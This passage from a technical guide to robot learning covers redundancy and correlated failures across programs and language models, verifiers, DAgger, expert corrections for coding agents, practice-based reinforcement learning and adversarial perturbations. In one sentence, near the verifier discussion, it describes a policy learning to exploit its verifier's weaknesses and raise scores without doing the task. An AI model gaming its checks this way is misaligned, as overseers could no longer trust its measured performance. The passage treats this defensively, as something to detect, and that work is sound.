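Jerks at regular intervals usually come from the joins between chunks, which in the example occur about twice a second. If the arm stops briefly at each join, it is waiting for the model. If it lurches, successive chunks probably follow different plans. Lengthening s makes the jerks less frequent, but real-time chunking addresses the cause.

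If the arm keeps reaching for where an object used to be, s is probably too large or the model too slow. Carrying out a whole chunk can also move an arm too far. In *From Grounding to Manipulation* (2025), a small arm often crashed into its surroundings when it carried out all four or five predicted actions. Carrying out only the first action stopped the crashes, and one policy then put a carrot in a pot in 80% of attempts. But when the same policy had to move two objects, it always stopped after the first.

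Stalling like this can be a sign that s is too small. The arm may hover over a part, repeat the same alignment, or switch back and forth between two plans. Li and colleagues observed a simple form of stalling in a policy that barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. When it replanned too soon, the new image was almost the same as the last one, so it predicted the same slow start and stalled. The policy worked best with s = 15, whereas a version from earlier in training worked best with s = 5.

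Slow drift is harder to diagnose because either the settings or the policy could be the cause. A builder can record the arm's distance from its intended path and mark when each new image arrives. If the distance grows within each chunk and drops after each image, a smaller s or a stiffer tracking loop should help. If it keeps growing after new images, the policy has not learned to recover, and looking more often will not help.

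## Adding redundancy, and when copies fail together

Looking more often cannot correct an error that the policy repeats on every new image, but another policy or a different kind of sensor might. Engineers call this *redundancy*. The simplest way to use it is a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a program each give a wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, because the probability that exactly two copies are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.1%.

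Copies can also share a weakness, so that a single cause makes them all fail, which is called *common-cause failure*. In the last column of the table, each copy still errs 10% of the time, but on 5% of inputs a shared cause makes every copy wrong.

| Copies | Error of the vote, independent errors | Error of the vote, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
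| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 5%. Voting also helps only when each copy is usually right. If three copies are each wrong 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 65% of the time.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth: N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two copies' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3.

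Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlation between pairs of copies does not determine how often all the copies fail. Suppose three copies each fail on 10 inputs out of 100, and each pair fails together on 4. If every pair fails on the same 4 inputs, a majority vote is wrong on those 4. If each pair fails on a different 4, the three copies never all fail together, but the vote is wrong on 12 inputs, more than the 10 that a single copy gets wrong.

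### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million test cases, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

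Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately.

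*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst group of three still failed 419 times.

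### Language models with the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

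A vote can therefore do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. Chen measured the equivalent of the 5% floor in the table, finding that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%).

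Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On the benchmark with the largest reduction, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but left 5.5 more unanswered.

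Combining one model's repeated answers to a question removes only the random part of its error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a model's repeated estimates scattered independently around their average, so combining them would cancel the scatter. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Adding more samples or more models would not remove that shared error.

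### A million steps without an error

Voting can be very effective when a task consists of small steps with nearly independent errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one error in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors.

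MAKER handles each move separately:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The software discards any reply that is very long or in the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to a fresh call of the model.

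If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

where k is the required lead. With p = 99.9% and k = 3, this is about one in a billion per move, or a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. With p = 99%, a lead of three would allow about one error, but a lead of four would reduce the expected number to 0.01. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

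MAKER completed the puzzle without an error because a short text could describe everything relevant to each move, and the right move was more likely than any wrong one. Errors also rarely recurred on the same move. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got none of them wrong both times. Each call started with a fresh context, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate there.

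The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result concerns carrying out a plan rather than finding one. The result also depends on the right answer being the most common. At p = 40%, the wrong answer would win the vote 77% of the time if the required lead were three, and more often if it were larger. Inserting a plug is harder to split into steps and vote on, because a camera may not show everything that matters and two proposed movements will almost never match exactly.

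### Extra sensors and joints

Two sensors can reveal an error, but a third may be needed to identify which one is wrong. If two sensors put the plug 12.1 and 47 mm above the table, at least one must be wrong. If a third gives 12.2 mm, the median is 12.2 mm, whereas the average is 23.8 mm, which is far from all three readings.

Averaging works better against ordinary noise. Four cameras with independent errors of about 0.4 mm give an average with an error of about 0.2 mm. But if all four are mounted on one bracket and it shifts by 1 mm, their average shifts by 1 mm too. A touch sensor in the gripper would not be affected by the bracket's shift, and it would also work in the dark.

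Mechanical parts can share weaknesses too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Spare motors on a robot may all depend on one power supply.

Six numbers describe a gripper's position and orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one to spare. If a joint locks, the arm may still reach the socket another way, but only if its controller detects the fault and works around it. A policy cloned from demonstrations with seven working joints has probably not learned to do this. The extra joint can also break. If each joint independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 5.9% with six joints and 6.8% with seven.

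### Several candidate actions and a verifier

A majority vote succeeds only when most copies are right, while a perfect verifier can pick out the right action if at least one copy proposes it. If three candidate actions are each right 40% of the time, independently, a vote succeeds 35% of the time and a perfect verifier succeeds 78% of the time.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier for each task on a robot's own successes and failures. At each decision, the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposed two action chunks, and the arm carried out the first eight actions of the one with the better predicted outcome. The table gives success on a real arm over 50 attempts per task and method.

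| Task | One candidate | Verifier chooses between two |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

The drawer result could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is too large for that. In simulation, the gain was smaller, from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing between the two candidates at random gave 77.5%, so the benefit came from the verifier, not the extra sample. The verifier increased the typical decision time by only 5.4%, from 681 to 718 milliseconds. Using GPT-6 as the verifier took 7.4 seconds and was no more successful.

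Larger verifiers can still help when the task allows enough time. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) used a vote to decide whether to open or close the gripper and a large verifier to choose the movement. Success rose by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar real tasks, but the system made only about 1.5 decisions per second.

The candidates also have to differ. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *DIVER* that a policy's proposals are nearly identical while the arm moves through free space and diverge at a few critical moments, such as just before a grasp. Training a verifier to concentrate on those moments raised success by up to 13.6 points over a single sample. Rewording the instruction produced a wider range of actions than repeated sampling did in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). More candidates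 do not always help. In a simulated pushing task in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), 16 candidates raised success from 42% to 51%, but fewer gave no improvement.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A machine can stop when its redundant copies disagree, even if nobody knows which copy is right. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold after a set delay. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A robot can compare the actions proposed by several networks, then stop or call a person if they differ too much.

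The alarm misses errors that the networks share. For two models making yes-or-no judgements, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the probability that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% of the time at ρ = 0 and 3.7% at ρ = 0.3. The alarm therefore misses 10% of either model's errors in the first case and 37% in the second.

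Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false claims. In one comparison, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

The other difficulty is false alarms, because two networks may propose different but equally good routes around an obstacle. Park and colleagues' results suggest that proposals often diverge before a grasp. The threshold for an alarm should therefore depend on how much the proposals differ at the same stage of successful attempts. If the steps were independent, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per step would interrupt 78% of 1,500-step attempts. Waiting for the disagreement to persist, as on the A310, reduces false alarms but delays the response. The robot also needs a safe way to stop, which is easier for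 an arm holding a plug than for a walking robot in mid-step.

### Deciding where to add a copy

A builder can estimate the benefit of a copy before installing it:

1. Collect about 100 failed attempts and find the first thing that went wrong in each.
2. Test the proposed copy on the recordings from just before those errors. If 40 failures began with a bad grasp and the copy proposes a good one in 25 of them, it can prevent at most about 25 failures.
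3. Allow for mistakes in choosing between copies. A verifier that picks the good grasp 80% of the time reduces the benefit to 20 failures.
4. Weigh this against the cost, added delay, false alarms and extra parts that can break. Improving the original component may be cheaper.
5. Run the complete system on the robot, and compare it with one that chooses between the copies at random.

The clearest sign that copies share a weakness is that they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If two sensors each fail in 50 of 1,000 tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 2.5, so 20 would be a strong warning. Other signs are identical wrong answers and an error rate that stops falling as the number of copies grows. Copies may fail together because they share training data, mountings or power supplies, or because the same adversarial patch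 works on several policies.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently choose the false claim.

A policy trained on a verifier's scores may learn to exploit that verifier's weaknesses. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot verifiers, suggests also scoring the policy's attempts with verifiers it never trained against. If only the training verifier's scores improve, the policy has probably learned to raise those scores rather than do the task.

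When failures are very rare, a test in which no copies fail together is only weak evidence that they fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software requires.

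## Training on the system's own mistakes

A policy cloned from smooth demonstrations has no example of what to do when a plug is 2 mm out of position. More smooth demonstrations won't provide one, so a builder has to collect data from the situations the policy will reach. Disturbing the expert a little during ordinary demonstrations takes the least effort. Having the expert correct the policy's own rollouts takes more, and letting the robot improve through its own practice takes the most.

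### Disturbing the expert

In *noise injection*, a computer adds small random changes to the expert's commands. Suppose a person is steering the plug along the centre line and the computer shifts it 0.5 mm to the left. The person sees the shift and steers 0.5 mm to the right. The recording then shows both the misaligned plug and the action that corrects it.

Zhang and colleagues give a recipe that collects all the data in one go:

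1. Record half of the demonstrations without any disturbance.
2. In the other half, add a random push of size up to σ to every action before the arm carries it out.
3. Record the action that the expert commanded, without the push.
4. Train on everything with ordinary behaviour cloning.

Step 3 is essential. When the researchers recorded the disturbed actions instead, the resulting policies failed badly.

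A single disturbed demonstration would have distinguished the braked system from the alternating system in the earlier example, because their experts behave identically only while the plug has no offset. If a disturbance creates an offset of 0.1 mm, the braked system's expert responds with a push of −0.14 mm and the alternating system's expert with +0.09 mm (ignoring tilt). The policy can then learn how to respond to an offset, which the original demonstrations did not show.

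Zhang and colleagues proved that this works even for a system that is unstable by itself, as long as it is incrementally stable under the expert's control. If the system and the policies are smooth and σ is not too large, the policy's squared error over a rollout of T steps is at most a constant times T/σ² times its squared error on the mixed demonstrations. Doubling the size of the pushes therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Without the pushes, the error in such systems can double at every step.

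The undisturbed half of the data covers states that the disturbed half can miss. For example, if an expert always brings the plug back to the exact centre in one step, but the computer pushes it at every step, the plug is almost never at the centre when the expert acts. The policy then gets almost no examples of what to do there. The pushes need no special design. A policy's own errors also enter through its actions, so random pushes on the actions move the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

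The researchers tested the recipe on two simulated robots, the running HalfCheetah and the two-legged Humanoid, over 300 steps. They compared it with two methods that collect data in several rounds: DAgger, in which the expert labels the policy's own rollouts, and DART, which adjusts the noise to resemble the policy's errors. All the methods used the same total number of demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, large enough pushes did about as well as the other two methods. On Humanoid they were more reliable, because DAgger's early policies produced poor rollouts and DART's noise could become too strong.

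Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require consulting the expert repeatedly. The proof supports this for smooth systems, but a plug that hits the edge of a socket does not behave smoothly. The experts in these experiments were programs that responded instantly, whereas a person takes more than 100 ms, or five steps at 50 actions per second, to make a voluntary correction. The actions recorded just after a push therefore do not yet correct it. The researchers left the added value of repeated rounds to future work, and they warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit very dexterous tasks.

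Noise also works poorly with long action chunks. The later actions in a chunk correct for pushes that came after the chunk's first image, so the policy has to predict these corrections without any information about the pushes.

### Asking the expert about the policy's rollouts

Small pushes teach recovery close to the expert's path. They won't teach an arm what to do after it has wedged the plug against the side of the socket. *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", collects examples wherever the policy ends up. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

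1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record every observation.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken at each of those observations.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep whichever policy performs best in validation.

For a small worked round, suppose that the demonstrations contain only centred plugs. The first policy behaves like the one-line model with a = 1.1: at each step it adds a fresh error of 0.01 mm and a tenth of the existing deviation. The expert would move the plug halfway back. After one rollout, the expert's labels include these:

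| Step | Deviation | Policy's action | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 mm | 0.03 mm further out | 0.08 mm back |
| 30 | 1.64 mm | 0.17 mm further out | 0.82 mm back |
| 50 | 11.6 mm | 1.2 mm further out | 5.8 mm back |

If the new policy learns to move the plug halfway back, a falls to 0.5, and the plug stays within 0.02 mm of the centre given the same fresh error. A second round would then add little. A real network usually needs more rounds, because each new policy reaches somewhat different situations.

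Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. Training on more ordinary laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the expert labelled one lap of about 1,000 images per round. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. At five images per second, 15 laps are about 50 minutes of driving.

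In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A cloned policy that ended up right against an obstacle often got stuck there because it had no example of how to get past. DAgger policies reached such positions during training, and the planner labeled them with the action it would take, so the policies learned to get free.

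DAgger also guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations that policy's own actions lead to, which is the error rate the uTε bound requires. The proof assumes that some available policy fits all the combined data well and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural network losses do not have this shape.

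The method has practical drawbacks. Labeling is slow, since a 30-second rollout at 50 actions per second contains 1,500 observations, which would take an expert 50 minutes to label at two seconds each. People also find it hard to judge how far to steer when their steering has no effect on what they see. Finally, an unfinished policy has to control the machine, which is harmless in a game but can be dangerous on a road.

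Early policies can also waste the expert's effort, for example by producing hundreds of images of Mario stuck at the same spot. So Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert control half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. This raised the average distance Mario travelled only from 2,980 to 3,030, out of about 4,250.

### Taking over when something goes wrong

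With a robot, it is usually easier for a person to watch the policy run and take over by remote control when it makes a mistake. Roboticists call this *human-gated DAgger*. The person steers normally and sees the effect, can prevent damage, and provides labels only where the policy needs them.

Companies now collect such data during paid work. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), the robotics company Ultra reports that its robot packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's remote staff step in when the robot has trouble, and their interventions become training data for the model's next version. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, reports in the same post that adding its data to the model's pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%.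 It is unclear how much of that gain came from takeovers rather than Weave's other recordings.

The person has to notice the mistake in time. If they wait until the prongs are grinding against the plastic, the policy learns how to back out of a jam but not how to correct the 2 mm error that caused it. Amin and colleagues add that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts' interventions vary in quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtler aspects of performance such as speed. In their view, takeovers are mainly good for fixing large mistakes.

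### Handing a language model's work to a stronger model

Language-model agents also drift away from the experts they learn from. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that can take up to 80 turns to fix bugs in existing software. They compared the histories of two student models with those of their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten problems with 50 runs per model. The students' histories diverged sharply from the expert's between about turns 10 and 30 and kept moving further away after that. The student with 32 billion parameters drifted about as much as the one with 7 billion.

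Ordinary DAgger is awkward here, as Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, explains. The expert would supply one action at a time, so there would be no finished repair to test. It would also have to process the whole history afresh at every turn, which is expensive. Lauffer and colleagues' alternative hands over only once:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
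2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the software gives the entire history to the expert, without mentioning that another model wrote it.
3. The expert finishes the job, and the software keeps the run only if the repair passes all the tests.
4. The student trains on the expert's part of the run and not on its own.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a repair and tested it.

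The table gives the larger student's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between their scores matter more than the absolute values.

| Additional training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
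| Corrected runs, with training on the student's part too | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4% |

The student fixed 20 more bugs when a third of the expert runs were replaced with corrected ones, with almost the same number of runs in total. Training the student on its own part of the corrected runs as well removed nearly all of the gain, presumably because it then also learned to repeat its mistakes. Including that part made no difference for the smaller student, so the effect may depend on the model. Builders who record human takeovers should still check whether their training data include the seconds just before the takeover.

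Training on repetitive runs was harmful even though those runs had passed every test. Some bugs were easy enough for an agent to fix despite getting stuck in a loop, and training on such a run reinforces the loop. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands, which was only 3.6% of the larger student's runs.

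The method needs a stronger model to act as the expert. Its training data also becomes outdated as the student improves, because the old mistakes no longer resemble the ones the student would make now. Collecting another round of data would address this.

A related method, *on-policy distillation*, has the student generate the entire run and rewards each action according to the probability the expert assigns it. This requires access to the expert's probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide.

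### Policies that copy their last action

Extra inputs can make a cloned policy worse. For example, a policy might receive its own previous action along with the camera image. In a 30-second demonstration at 50 actions per second, the person might change their movement 30 times. The rule "repeat the last action" is then right at 1,470 of 1,500 steps, or 98% of the time, so it scores very well on held-out demonstrations. In a rollout, however, the arm starts at rest, and a policy that has learned this rule never moves it.

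The previous action predicts the next one because the person chose both in response to the position of the plug. A policy that treats the previous action as the cause of the next makes a mistake researchers call *causal confusion*. A history of images can lead to the same mistake, because successive images show how the arm has just been moving. This may be one reason policies with a full history of images usually perform poorly, as Lazzati and colleagues found.

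Some researchers have tried to identify the inputs that cause the expert's actions and remove the rest. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that the problem is just another form of covariate shift, since the previous action comes from the expert during training and from the policy afterwards. If so, data from the policy's own rollouts should help. An arm that never starts moving produces hundreds of observations in which the last action was "stay still" and the expert's label is "move", so repeating the last action no longer fits the data.

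How much help the policy needs depends on which of three regimes the task belongs to:

- In the *easy* regime, one of the available policies matches the expert. With enough demonstrations, ordinary behaviour cloning finds it.
- In the *hard* regime, no available policy matches the expert exactly, and the policy's errors lead to situations that the demonstrations never contain. The builder has to ask the expert what to do there.
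- The *Goldilocks* regime lies between these. No policy matches exactly, but the demonstrations contain every situation the policy reaches, if only rarely. Suppose that a 1 mm offset appears in 1% of demonstration images and 10% of rollout images. Giving those images ten times the weight in training corrects the imbalance. This takes a simulator, to find out where the policy goes, but no new labels.

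In the hard regime, the demonstrations contain no examples of some states that the learned policy reaches, so reweighting them cannot help. The paper's methods for the Goldilocks regime also assume that the expert can recover from a mistake in a single step. The paper calls for benchmarks that behaviour cloning cannot easily solve, because many popular ones fall into the easy regime. A cloned policy's high score on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on harder tasks.

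### Learning from good and bad attempts

Practice can improve the qualities that corrections leave alone, such as speed. But a robot's own attempts contain mistakes, and a policy that simply copied them would learn to repeat them. Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, labels each action as better or worse than usual and trains on all of them. It starts with a vision-language-action model that has already trained on demonstrations of the task:

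1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The software uses these predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, the amount by which it sped up or delayed the task.
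4. The policy trains on all the data with an extra line of text in its input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Expert corrections always count as positive.
5. When the robot works, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps when the arm reaches for the plug, and 320 after the next 50 steps. The arm has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the prediction had fallen only to 380, the advantage would be −30. The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's attempts counted as positive.

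The value function can also help identify the action that caused a failure. If a robot picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle, it may fail to insert the holder many seconds later. A good value function predicts more remaining steps at the moment of the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

The table lists the attempts and the results. Throughput means successful completions per hour, and the baseline for each throughput comparison is the same model after training on demonstrations but before practice.

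| Task and time limit | Attempts on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Success above 90%; throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved; success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso, 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved; success above 90% |
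| Assemble, label and stack a box, 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The varied laundry results are for button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Most of the remaining box assembly failures were attempts that ran out of time. The trained robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

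Most of these experiments combined practice with corrections, so they do not show how much each contributed. The exception is the T-shirt task, where practice alone was enough. In a stricter version, the robot had to fold one shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. Amin and colleagues attribute this result to practice alone, although their appendix also lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment.

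The labels seem to matter as much as the data. Two established reinforcement learning methods, given the same T-shirt data, struggled to improve on the policy the robot had before practice. RECAP still needs people to mark attempts, intervene and reset the scene. The robot also explores little, mostly trying small variations on what it already does.

### Practising only the hardest seconds

Retraining a whole vision-language-action model takes a lot of data and computing, and often only one part of the task needs it. One task in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) is to fit an electric screwdriver onto a tiny screw, which requires sub-millimetre precision. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 cm from the gripper, so a one-degree error in the grip moves the tip by 1.7 mm.

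Xu and colleagues used this method for their charger and network cable. The large model stays fixed during practice. It compresses its internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the *RL token*. A much smaller network takes this token and the large model's proposed action chunk and produces an adjusted chunk. Training discourages large departures from the proposal unless a second small network predicts a better result. It also sometimes hides the proposal so that the first small network cannot simply copy it. Both networks are small enough for the robot to update them hundreds of times per second as it works.

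The network-cable task needed 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours including resets and other overhead. The table gives how long the insertion typically takes, converted to seconds at 50 steps per second.

| Controller | Median steps | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 228 | 4.6 s |
| Person by remote control | 146 | 2.9 s |
| After practice | 66 | 1.3 s |

Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the dataset. The method assumes that the large model can already bring the cable to the port, and a person still has to choose which seconds of the task to practise.

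A better general model could make some of this specialised training unnecessary. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), released a month later, matched the company's fine-tuned specialist models on a wide range of dexterous tasks. It also folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. A builder should therefore try the latest general model on the task before starting a programme of practice.

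### Practising in a randomised simulator

A robot can fail repeatedly in simulation without breaking anything, but its policy may come to rely on details that the simulator gets wrong. *Domain randomisation* varies details such as friction, mass, motor strength, delays, lighting and camera position from one attempt to the next, so that the real robot's conditions fall within the range covered in training.

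Suppose a command to move the plug 1 mm actually moves it g mm, and the builder knows only that g is between 0.5 and 2. If a policy commands a correction of k times the plug's deviation, each step multiplies that deviation by 1 − gk.

If the simulator always uses g = 1, the best policy has k = 1 and removes any deviation in one step. On a real arm with g = 2, each step of that policy multiplies the deviation by −1, so the plug swings from side to side forever. The best worst-case choice is k = 0.8, which keeps the factor between −0.6 and 0.6, so every deviation shrinks. But at either end of the range, this policy needs six steps to bring a 2 mm deviation below 0.1 mm. At g = 1 it needs two steps, compared with one for the specialised policy.

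A policy with memory can recover some of this loss. If it commands a 1 mm movement and observes 2 mm, it can infer that g = 2 and halve its next command. Lee and colleagues' walking robot similarly inferred the terrain from a history of its joint measurements.

Randomisation also slows learning. In 2018, OpenAI reported that a robot hand needed about three years of simulated experience to learn to turn an object in its fingers, and about 100 years to reach similar performance when the simulator varied the physics and appearance.

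This approach works well for walking. A walking robot has only a few main points of contact, where its feet meet the ground, and engineers can measure its weight and motors fairly accurately. The policy can often work from joint and balance sensors, which are much easier to simulate than camera images. The robot can usually recover from a slightly misplaced foot at the next step, so the simulator need not be exact.

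Inserting a plug leaves less room for error, because whether the prongs slide in or jam can depend on a tenth of a millimetre of clearance, the bend of a cable and the friction between two particular surfaces. The simulator has to vary all of these enough to cover the real socket, but if it varies them widely, the policy may learn to push slowly and cautiously everywhere. Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate.

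Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the complexities of the physical world. They are not neutral, because their company has built its approach on data from real robots. Lee and colleagues' walking robot is a counterexample. Hausman and Springenberg's argument is more convincing for the final millimetre of an insertion, where 15 minutes on the real cable makes it unnecessary to model the cable.

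### Choosing a method

The choice of method can start with how easily the expert can label data. If the expert is a program, such as a planner with full information in simulation, labels are easy to get and DAgger is a natural choice. Human experts find disturbed demonstrations and takeovers easier than labelling, since both use the normal remote control. If even the best people are too slow or inconsistent at the task, more of their corrections will not help much, and the robot needs to practise against a reward.

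Before training in simulation, a builder can check the simulator by replaying the commands from about 20 real attempts. If the simulated plug ends up close to where the real one did, even in the attempts that jammed, practice in simulation is worthwhile. If the two match in free space but not after contact, the robot can still learn the approach in simulation and learn the insertion on the real hardware.

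The choice of method also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Noise injection keeps the expert in control throughout, but the pushes should be smaller near anything fragile. DAgger and reinforcement learning let an imperfect policy act, so they need force limits and a person who can stop the machine. When a single failure could injure someone, early training should take place in simulation or on a test rig.

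A sensible order for the arm with the plug is to disturb half of the demonstrations during the approach, let a person take over during the first few hundred attempts, and then have the arm practise the last few seconds by itself, where a failed insertion does little harm and success is easy to detect. The builder should test the whole task again after each round, with enough attempts to tell a real change from luck, and should not give up after one bad result. In Amin and colleagues' box-assembly experiment, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

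## Why tiny chosen changes fool neural networks

Practice can teach a robot's policy to recover from its own mistakes, but it gives little protection against a sticker designed to mislead the policy, because the robot will almost never see such a pattern by chance. Researchers agree that such patterns exist for almost every ordinary neural network, but disagree about why. The choice of defence depends partly on the cause. If the cause is in the training data, for example, switching to another kind of network won't remove it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are much cheaper to test than robots.

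### Adding up small changes

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let c be its correct class. An attacker looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

the network's answer for x + δ is not c, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget. If ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single number, ε limits how much each pixel can change. If ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ε limits the total distance between the original and altered inputs. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular one.

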